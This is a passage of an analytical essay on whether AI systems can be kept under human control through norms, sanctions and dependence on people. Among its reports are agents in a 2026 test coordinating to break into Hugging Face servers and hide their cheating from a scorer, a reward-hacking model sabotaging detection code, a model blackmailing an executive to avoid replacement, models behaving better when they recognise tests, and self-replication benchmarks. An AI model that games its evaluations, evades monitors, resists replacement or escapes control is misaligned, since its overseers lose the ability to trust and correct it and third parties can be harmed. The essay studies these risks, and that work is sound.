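The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated a similar observation as a condition for law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed some simple facts about human beings that explain why every lasting society has rules against violence and theft. One is approximate equality. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is so much stronger that he can dominate the others for long without help. Even the strongest man has to sleep. Similarly, the officers of the *Planter* lost their ship when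 they went ashore for the night.

Hart thought that law between states works differently from law within them because states are so unequal. A police force can usually arrest any one criminal, but punishing a great power is much more dangerous, and a small state may have no way to do it. As a result, international law has never had sanctions as organised as those within a country.

The failures in the table show that equality between individuals protects a ruler only if his enemies find it hard to cooperate. One mamluk was no stronger than other trained men and had to sleep too, but several hundred mamluks could guard one another. Hart allowed for this by adding that nobody can dominate others "without co-operation". Distrust and conflicting ambitions usually make cooperation hard for people.

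Barnett cited a theory of bargaining that leads to the same conclusion about inequality. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents should usually prefer a settlement to a war, because war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting, war is worth 50 to it, and the weaker side can keep as much as 50 in a settlement. If the stronger side has a 99% chance and would lose 1, war is worth 98, and the weaker side can keep at most 2.

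Both bargains avoid a war, so Fearon's argument holds for both. Byrnes replied to Barnett that a settlement of the second kind amounts to extortion and gets worse as the weaker side has less to offer. Hume made the same point, though not in terms of bargaining. Institutions that reward cooperation can benefit both sides, but how much the weaker side gets depends on what it could do if cooperation ended.

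On the dispute between norms and incentives, Hart did not think fear is the normal reason people obey the law. He thought sanctions exist to assure those who would obey willingly that others will not take advantage of them. Byrnes's honest majority needs this assurance, and Barnett's institutions provide it.

Hart argued that a legal system can exist even if ordinary citizens obey it for any reason, including fear, but that judges and other officials must accept its basic rules as a common standard for their own conduct and criticise colleagues who depart from them. He added that a government can coerce people only if enough others cooperate with it voluntarily. These supporters can be a small, privileged group, and they can use the law to oppress everyone else.

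### Three things "alignment" could mean

Critics of LeCun's staff argument sometimes say that the human cases presuppose alignment, which AI developers do not yet know how to guarantee. This objection can mean at least three things, and the cases support some of them much more strongly than others.

Shared values can mean that the stronger party shares the weaker party's goals. This makes control easier and reduces the need for supervision, but few of the cases depend on it. Shareholders pay for performance because they expect executives to want other things, such as larger offices and easier work. Soldiers serve governments they voted against, and the Dora prisoners wanted Germany to lose. The best evidence that shared goals matter comes from the civil servants Brehm and Gates studied, who worked hard mainly because they thought the work was worth doing. The Soviet engineers who wanted their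 country to have good aircraft are another example, although they also feared the Kolyma camps.

The objection can also mean that the stronger party rejects certain means, whatever its goals. The South Korean officers who refused to drag lawmakers out of the chamber are the best support for this reading, even if some also feared being put on trial. The Athenian taxi drivers who charged foreigners the right fare and the Scandinavian diplomats support it too. The evidence from executives is weaker because the risk of exposure could explain most of their honesty.

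The slave soldiers support the second reading. Their training made them loyal to one man but gave them no norm against killing his heir, and control often ended when he died. Robert Smalls and the prisoners at Dora are evidence against that reading as a general rule. They had no moral objection to sabotage or escape, but their masters still got useful work from them for months or years.

On the third reading, control can work even if the agent is entirely selfish, as long as enough of the people who would have to stop it are not. This fits more of the cases than either of the other readings. Executives face courts whose judges mostly refuse bribes, and employees who sometimes report fraud for no reward. A patient who sues her surgeon relies on other doctors to testify truthfully, though there is little evidence that they do. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because the officers under MacArthur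 accepted that a president may dismiss a general. The sultans had no comparable enforcers outside the barracks until Mahmud II created them.

The forced specialists also fit this explanation, but make it less reassuring. The SS could control prisoners who hated it because enough guards would shoot on command. Byrnes says that the drive to follow norms works "no matter what the norm is". Approval Reward would have helped a guard at Dora take pride in his vigilance, and it would have helped a mamluk stand by his comrades against the sultan. It protects a weaker party only when the people the enforcers admire think that party should be in charge.

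Even this reading is not strictly necessary, since mutual suspicion can keep selfish colonels loyal for a time. But it gives them no reason to restore an elected government once it has fallen, as strikers and civil servants had to do in Berlin in 1920.

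## Whether AI systems hold human norms

In most of the human cases, control depended on someone voluntarily following a rule. If that is why control worked, these cases give reason for optimism about AI only to the extent that AI systems hold norms too. Whether they do may depend on how developers build them.

### Imitation, reward and maximisation

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes considers three kinds of advanced AI. The most hopeful case is the large language model, which learns by predicting enormous amounts of text that people wrote. Nearly all those people had the drive he calls Approval Reward, so he is not surprised that language models, which imitate them, behave to some extent as if they had it too.

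A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a numerical reward that its programmers define, such as points in a game. Byrnes says such an agent would have no Approval Reward unless the programmers wrote it into the reward, and nobody knows how to do that. Researchers almost always reward what an agent does, not what it thinks. Even a good copy of the human drive might work differently in a machine that did not grow up with a human body in a human society. Byrnes counts LeCun among the researchers who expect advanced AI to be this kind of agent or something similar. If they are right, LeCun's non-dominating staff member would not pick up scruples by imitating people, and its designers would have to build them in.

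The third kind is an idealised agent that ranks all possible futures and always picks the action with the best expected result. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward cannot fit into such an agent under the usual assumptions. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want it, partly because of what his friends would think, but the idealised agent has no separate source of opinions about its own goals. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep that goal, because changing it would make a cure less likely. It would keep a promise only when doing so led to a future it ranked higher, so the weight of norms, N, would be zero unless the ranking itself penalised broken promises.

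Today's AI agents do not fit any of these groups well. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. An agent can therefore start with norms copied from people and then learn from rewards that don't depend on those norms. Byrnes answers "Beats me" when asked whether the copied norms are real and will last. He expects ruthless AI anyway, because he doesn't think language models will lead to AI as generally capable as people. That gives him a reason to set the question aside, but companies are already giving more and more work to agents built on language models.

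### Do copied norms survive further training?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several reasons for hope in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He wrote it shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, though he says he speaks only for himself. He points out that evolution could not make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because for most of history they had no concept of genetic fitness. By contrast, a language model learns what honesty and harm are from human writing before developers start to reward it for being honest or harmless. This knowledge does not make a model honest, but it makes training for honesty more likely to produce something like honesty rather than a strange substitute that happened to earn the same rewards.

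Carlsmith also thinks that fairly basic training has worked better than a pessimist should have expected, since models often behave well in situations unlike those they were trained on. He complains that people who worry about AI treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This complaint is reasonable, but how much the good cases should count depends on why the models behaved well.

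Pessimists reply that the good behaviour is fake, or will break down as models become more powerful. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in November 2025 that supports part of this worry. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

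When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly did not spread to other kinds of misconduct. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others. If so, it had absorbed something real about human norms, which is also why a small violation did so much damage. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training has this effect.

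### Norms that need not be human

Carlsmith also argues that a safe AI may not need human-like motives. He accepts that it would be disastrous to let an AI with slightly wrong goals pursue them without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option for seizing power. Its motives could be very strange as long as it reliably rejected those options in the situations it actually met. He compares it to software that recognises cats in photographs. Such software makes mistakes no person would make, because it does not identify cats the way people do, but it can still be reliable enough to use.

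Carlsmith describes an AI's choice in terms of four motives, which correspond roughly to the terms in the condition for obedience. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power it could gain (G), and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (S). Satisfaction is how content it is with its best option short of rebellion, which is close to D. Inhibition, in which Carlsmith puts much of his hope, is its aversion to the things it would have to do to gain power (N).

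The inhibition has to apply to actions, not to their results. An agent with this kind of rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime might resist being switched off, because it could then follow no more instructions. An AI that considers only whether its next action follows instructions would let people switch it off. The South Korean officers who sent their soldiers to the National Assembly but would not drag out its members had a norm of roughly this kind, or at least acted as if they did.

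Some theorists doubt that advanced AI could have such motives. They argue that an agent without consistent goals can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, and that a very capable agent would not let this happen. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment even if they change over time, and that being hard to exploit in this way matters less to success in the real world than qualities such as energy and charm. He takes more seriously the practical problem that an AI that has to make money without breaking the law will often find the law an obstacle, and the better it is at making money, the more ways around the law it will find.

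This matters because an inhibition can cover one route to power and miss another that is just as harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's inhibitions have a 95% chance of ruling out any particular route, independently of the others. The chance of ruling out every route is then about 60% if there are ten and about 8% if there are fifty. Real inhibitions would not be independent, since a general aversion to deceiving people would rule out many routes at once. People often handle a new temptation by asking what someone they respect would think of them, which works even for crimes nobody has thought of before. An AI with strange motives might have no equivalent, and Carlsmith concedes that it is harder to predict how strange motives will apply in a new case. He thinks relying on such motives in AI smarter than people would be "extremely dangerous", even though it might work.

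### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents with an opportunity to break rules on a large scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents behaved and what they wrote in their reasoning. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing worth about $400,000. OpenAI also chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their report.

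To test how well its agents could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Most of the agents' joint work went into finding a way to fool the automated scorer. On 11 July, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95% of these agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

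Many of the other 500 agents had probably finished before the attack or arrived as it was winding down, since agents started and stopped at different times between 8 and 13 July. Their not joining therefore doesn't mean they refused. Of the 533 agents that were active when the attack began and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, so about 50 at most could have taken part from the start and did not. A small fraction of agents on the board kept to their own tasks throughout, but they did not necessarily object to the attack.

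But the 90% figure doesn't estimate what share of AI agents would join an attack. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and most never appeared on the board. Those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat, often because their task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so their figures show how agents already breaking rules responded to an invitation to break more.

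Agents frequently acknowledged that the attack was outside their task in the samples that the investigators checked for this, and none of those agents concluded that OpenAI wanted it. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another decided that the attack was malicious and took no part in it. A third could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

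None of the agents told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few raised the problem on the message board, which they treated as an authority. The lack of an obvious channel is a partial excuse, since a human employee would usually have a manager to call, but it does not explain why so few agents thought of reporting.

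Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
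| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents do not seem to have sought power for its own sake or meant Hugging Face any harm. They were trying to get a passing score, and the norms that might have stopped them were too weak. That was the danger of an agent with goal alignment but little norm compliance. Even their goal was not quite OpenAI's, because OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking skill, and a faked score would have made the measurement worthless.

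### Loyalty to the wrong group

The agents did follow norms among themselves. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, apologised for false alarms and set up rules about who could change what. The investigators noticed no agents that took from the others while avoiding shared work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to keep its promise.

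If imitating people produces this, then Byrnes's hopeful case is partly right but less comforting than it sounds. The mamluks also had strong duties to their comrades, and those duties made it easier for them to overthrow a sultan. Norms of fairness, reciprocity and keeping promises protect outsiders only if the group thinks those norms apply to outsiders.

The self-sacrifice also has less flattering explanations. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so their sacrifice was not very generous. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

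Fear of a penalty did not make the agents more honest either. They had worked out early on how to produce a correct answer without doing the task, but believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for it. OpenAI was not running that check. Many of the agents responded to the expected penalty by looking for better ways to hide the cheating. At least 20% became interested in altering the records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small test alterations. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scorer, and only rarely about deceiving people.

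The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which weakens the evidence because other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The copies reading the transcripts tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch them lying but are not confident that they would have noticed. If the copies biased the results, they probably made the agents look better than they were.

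Earlier accounts were more favorable to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts also point to a lack of malice, but they count against the suggestion that the models didn't think they were cheating. They also count against LeCun's view that the agents did exactly what people had asked. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI itself describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

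According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began communicating unexpectedly with one another in May, two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Wijk and colleagues write that agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and that their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, dealt with the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. It let the experiments restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were passing messages to one another again. The repair had closed one route but had not made the agents less willing to look for another. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research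 model and barred even its own researchers from using it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Good conduct in a test is harder to interpret than bad conduct, which shows that a model's norms failed at least once. The developer running the test can retrain the model or cancel its release. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, just as an Athenian taxi driver might charge the right fare to a passenger he takes for an inspector. The model may do this without fear if it has learned that such situations call for good behaviour.

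Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

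Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had found a much larger difference a few months earlier. They gave the model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They also told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test and in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, although the model reached these conclusions itself, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

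Later models recognise tests more often, which makes the problem worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, says the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated examiner. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved more in some cases. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without much more work.

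The more often a model can recognise that it is being tested, the weaker a clean record is as evidence of good norms. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have good norms and never misbehave, or to have none and misbehave only in a fifth of the tests it fails to recognise. The model then passes 20 tests in a row. If a model without norms would recognise half of the tests, it would have a 12% chance of passing all 20, so the developer can be about 89% confident that the model has good norms. If it would recognise 95% of them, it would have an 82% chance of passing them all, and the developer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 55%. If it would recognise every test, passing would not justify any increase in confidence, however many tests there were.

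The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test but attacked anyway. They thought the test was about hacking and that a scorer would check only how they had solved their task. Knowing about a test seems to improve a model's conduct mainly when the model thinks the test is of its conduct. The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and they made little effort to disguise it, so it is better evidence of their norms than polite answers in a safety test would be. The agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out therefore gives the optimists a small but real piece of evidence, because it expected no reward for refusing and hundreds of its peers were joining in.

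## Whether sanctions and dependence on people can restrain AI systems

Few of the agents on that message board seem to have refused to join the attack. When an AI system's norms are too weak to restrain it, people have to rely on what it would lose by defecting, either because someone would punish it or because it depends on people.

### What could punish an AI system

A developer can shut an AI system down, retrain it to pursue different goals, or cut off its access to tools, money and computing power. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest how courts could sanction a system that nobody owns. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies and then causes harm. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell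 it to pay the victims. A court could likewise seize the AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

Arresting a ship affects its owners' future conduct because they want the ship back. Seizing an ownerless AI system's money might compensate the victims, but it would deter the system only if the system wanted something it would lose. Barnett gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Even if it doesn't fear death, it has a reason to avoid deactivation, because it cannot make or buy paperclips while deactivated. Retraining would also be a loss, because the retrained system might not care about paperclips. But a system that wants only to finish today's task would lose nothing if its developer deleted it tomorrow.

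Developers who rely on the threat of shutdown face a trade-off, because the long-term goals that make shutdown a real penalty also give a system more to gain from seizing power. A system with only short-term goals has less reason to attempt a takeover, but developers have little to threaten it with. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing little more than a passing score, so a threat about the following month would probably have had no effect on them.

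Copying also makes sanctions stronger before an AI system escapes and weaker afterwards. A developer can retrain or withdraw every copy that still runs on its own machines, as OpenAI did with its research model after the attack, whereas an employer who catches a dishonest clerk cannot dismiss everyone with the same character. But if a thousand copies are all working to make more paperclips, deleting one hardly sets back that goal, and a system that has escaped can hide copies in different places. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. A single copy survives 10% of the time, but at least one of ten survives 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty survives more than 99% of the time. In practice these figures are too high, because finding one copy would help the authorities find others.

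People often cannot keep up with AI systems that work quickly and in large numbers, so developers use other AI systems to monitor them. Penalties then depend on the monitors, much as Truman's dismissal of MacArthur depended on MacArthur's officers. If a monitor notices 90% of violations and reports every violation it notices, an offender escapes 10% of the time. If it reports only half of those it notices, the offender escapes 55% of the time. If it shares the offender's goals and reports none, the offender always escapes. A monitor trained separately and rewarded for exposing violations would have less reason to cover them up, but people would need to check its accusations, because it could also earn the reward by making false ones.

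Even perfect detection does not help if the AI expects the penalty anyway, as Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Software companies routinely replace old versions, and a company would gladly swap a system that shares 40% of its goals for one that shares 80%. A system that already expects deletion has little more to lose by misbehaving, though deletion today is still worse than deletion next year. Developers can also give their systems something to lose. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A developer could turn such a promise into a sanction by withholding it from models that misbehaved.

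Most sanctions also disappear if defection succeeds, because nobody is left to impose them. Salib and Goldstein suggest an exception, a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an AI takeover. They base it on a Russian system that could launch nuclear missiles even after the country's leaders had died. They think the loss of these chips would harm the AI more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other chips. The mechanism would reduce what the AI gained by winning, so it could deter even an AI that was sure to win. However, an AI that could defeat humanity might disable the mechanism first, and people might set it off by accident.

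### What AI systems need from people

An AI system needs electricity, chips that people design, make and install, and technicians who replace failed parts and keep the machines cool. Renting servers takes money, and cloud companies and banks often ask customers to prove who they are. AI systems have no legal standing to own property or enforce a contract, so to obtain anything, a system has to act through a person, deceive one, or steal.

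AI systems depend partly on a particular developer and partly on human society. A copy running on rented servers would no longer need the company that trained it, but it would still need the power grid and chip factories. Similarly, the mamluks who fled Egypt and found work in Syria no longer depended on Egypt's rulers, but they still depended on Syria's.

In April 2025, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover what a model would have to do to leave its developer and spread by itself: obtain money and computing power, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, start copies on new machines, and keep them running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the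 hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 75%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts someone who can prevent the next.

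Those results come from models that are now old. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole credentials and used another company's servers, which suggests that some of the steps have become easier. But to run independently, a large model also needs expensive specialised hardware, whose owner would probably notice the theft. Any escaped copy would still depend on people to keep that hardware supplied with power and parts.

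### How automation removes the need for people

That last kind of dependence could end if robots and AI systems learned to run the power stations, mines and factories without people. Long before then, automation could make powerful people depend less on everyone else, and people could lose control without any AI disobeying an order.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that if AI could do most valuable work, every government and company would be in a similar position to states that live off oil or minerals. Rulers of such states have less reason to educate citizens or keep them healthy than rulers who tax their citizens' work. In their hypothetical office, an AI system works 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee and costs $10,000 a year. The company first stops hiring juniors, then uses a recession to lay off those it has, and later replaces their managers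 with better systems. A boss who likes his staff cannot easily stop, because competitors that automate will undercut him. Regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this down. Drago and Laine call the final stage, a company with no human employees, their most speculative.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, votes and consumer choices may not be enough to keep institutions responsive to people. Losses of human influence in one area could also cause losses in another, for example if companies with few human workers used their profits to lobby for laws that favoured AI. Most people could gradually lose influence over the owners of AI systems even if each system did exactly what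 its owner asked.

Automation could help a would-be ruler even more directly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI systems could replace those people. Kapp failed in Berlin because civil servants and workers refused to work for him, and the soldiers in Seoul never cleared the chamber for Yoon. A leader with AI soldiers and officials might not need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems built with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

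The danger is greater when the AI systems are copies of one model. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has an even chance of going along with it. All ten would agree about once in a thousand attempts. If copies of one AI model hold all ten posts and all make the same choice, with an even chance of going along, the plotter succeeds half the time. Human commanders influence one another, so the real gap is smaller, but unlike the copies, they do not all share the same hidden flaw.

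Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems more widely. A model that reliably refused would do so in all ten posts, which would be safer than relying on ten people to refuse. But this remedy replaces dependence on people with norms, so it works only if developers can give AI systems norms that last.

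### A game before and after legal rights

Salib and Goldstein would instead create dependence on purpose, by giving advanced AI systems a legal way to trade with people. They first consider an AI without such rights that has goals its owner doesn't share, plans well, and could defeat humanity but could also lose. The AI knows that its owner wants to replace it with a more obedient system, and that the police and army would help the owner if it resisted. They represent this situation with invented payoffs, listing the AI's first in each cell.

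| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so for people it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

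Protecting AI systems from deletion would not reliably solve the dilemma. People could still make a protected AI work for them, and it would rebel unless it got more than 1,000 by obeying. People would have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Meeting both conditions takes more than 4,000, and a one-sided attack has a payoff of 5,000 in the table, which is enough. But if that payoff were 3,999, no division could satisfy both sides and the original dilemma would remain. People might also withdraw the protection later, since they give something up to provide it.

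Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without an enforceable contract, each side would expect the other to take the goods and give nothing in return. If a cheated party can go to court, both sides prefer to keep the bargain. A contract for one vaccine is small enough for a court to enforce, but a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the loser would not survive to sue.

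Each exchange earns both sides 3 in their example, which is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect at least that many, the choice looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

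Trading is now the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking is still the best response to one who attacks, so each side has to believe that the other will trade. If a future of trade is worth 5,001, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below about 0.1%. That threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000 and to 83% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while people could still dominate the AI, because giving up that advantage would be a convincing sign of good faith.

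Their calculation also leaves out the possibility that trade will end or that the parties care less about distant gains. They say that allowing for this would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the effect is small. If each exchange has more than about a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected value of all future exchanges stays below 5,000, however long the game could continue. Larger gains from each exchange would make trade more robust, but nobody knows how large those gains would be.

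Another of the model's assumptions favours peace more than it seems to. An AI that attacks gets a total of 5,000 whenever it does so, as if it forfeited everything it had already earned. A real AI might trade for years, keep the computing power it had bought, and then attack. Its decision at each point would depend on the value of the trade still to come, so past cooperation would not prevent an attack once future trade looked unprofitable.

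Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade is associated with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence, and about twice as many studies find that trade between countries promotes peace as find the opposite. These cases are weak evidence about AI because neither side could copy itself or easily do without other people. Their proposal partly accounts for this difference by denying AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, since either could quickly upset the balance. Courts would also penalise an AI according to how much an offence helped it gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

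### Legal freedoms and undetected crimes

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a relatively weak AI would do. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any of them could take over the world. If their owners can change or delete them at will, such agents have good reason to hide their goals or try to escape. If they can earn money and spend it openly, many have less reason to do either. In his example, an AI that wants paperclips could buy them. Barnett would keep some technical controls and would not let AI systems steal or kill. He also thinks people would lose little from the policy if developers succeeded in giving AI systems the right goals, since such systems could give their earnings back to people.

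Steven Byrnes compared the part of this argument about deception to giving burglars money so that they don't have to sneak in at night. He argued that however much the law allows, an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for a way to get it undetected. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, may get more of them by owning property, but it might get still more by also secretly starting a pandemic.

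He imagined an AI that would double its wealth, on average, by starting a pandemic that killed the people it did business with. It has a 40% chance of getting caught. Suppose it owns 10, gains 10 if the pandemic works, and loses everything if it is caught. The pandemic is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to the AI, so it goes ahead. If it also expects to earn 20 from future legal business and would lose that too, the pandemic is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and it obeys the law. Barnett's freedoms can therefore prevent a crime by giving the AI future income to lose, but only if it is likely enough to get caught. If that chance falls to 10%, the crime is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and the same AI commits it.

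### Would AI systems keep needing people?

Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on people having something to sell. They accept that AI systems may eventually become better than people at every useful task, but argue that people could still trade with them. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take an hour but charge $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI system whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its chips to search for primes.

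This works if the AI lacks chips, which people can live without, but fails if it lacks energy, which people also need. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might avoid the conflict by developing fusion power, but that would help only if developing it were easier than taking the power people already had.

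On the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan pressed Salib on whether people could live on what AI systems would pay them. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that wages would cover food. Drago and Laine summarise Barnett's own reasons for expecting wages to fall: a flood of AI workers could make labour cheap compared with capital, owners of land and other things in fixed supply could take a growing share of income, and AI systems, which don't need to eat, could work for less than a person needs to survive. Filan added that explaining a job to a human might take a very intelligent AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that all this could happen and said that people should be "medium worried" about war.

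Salib also told Filan that both sides must believe the trade could continue indefinitely. If both can foresee a date when people will have nothing left to offer, each expects war then and has a reason to strike first. Filan asked whether people should avoid finding out if such a date is coming. Salib briefly considered this but preferred to learn more, partly because people could use the law to influence what happens later. They might let an AI keep its rights only if it accepted limits that slowed further AI progress. The AI would agree to this only if it preferred a safer share of the gains to a gamble on winning everything.

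### The fear of being next

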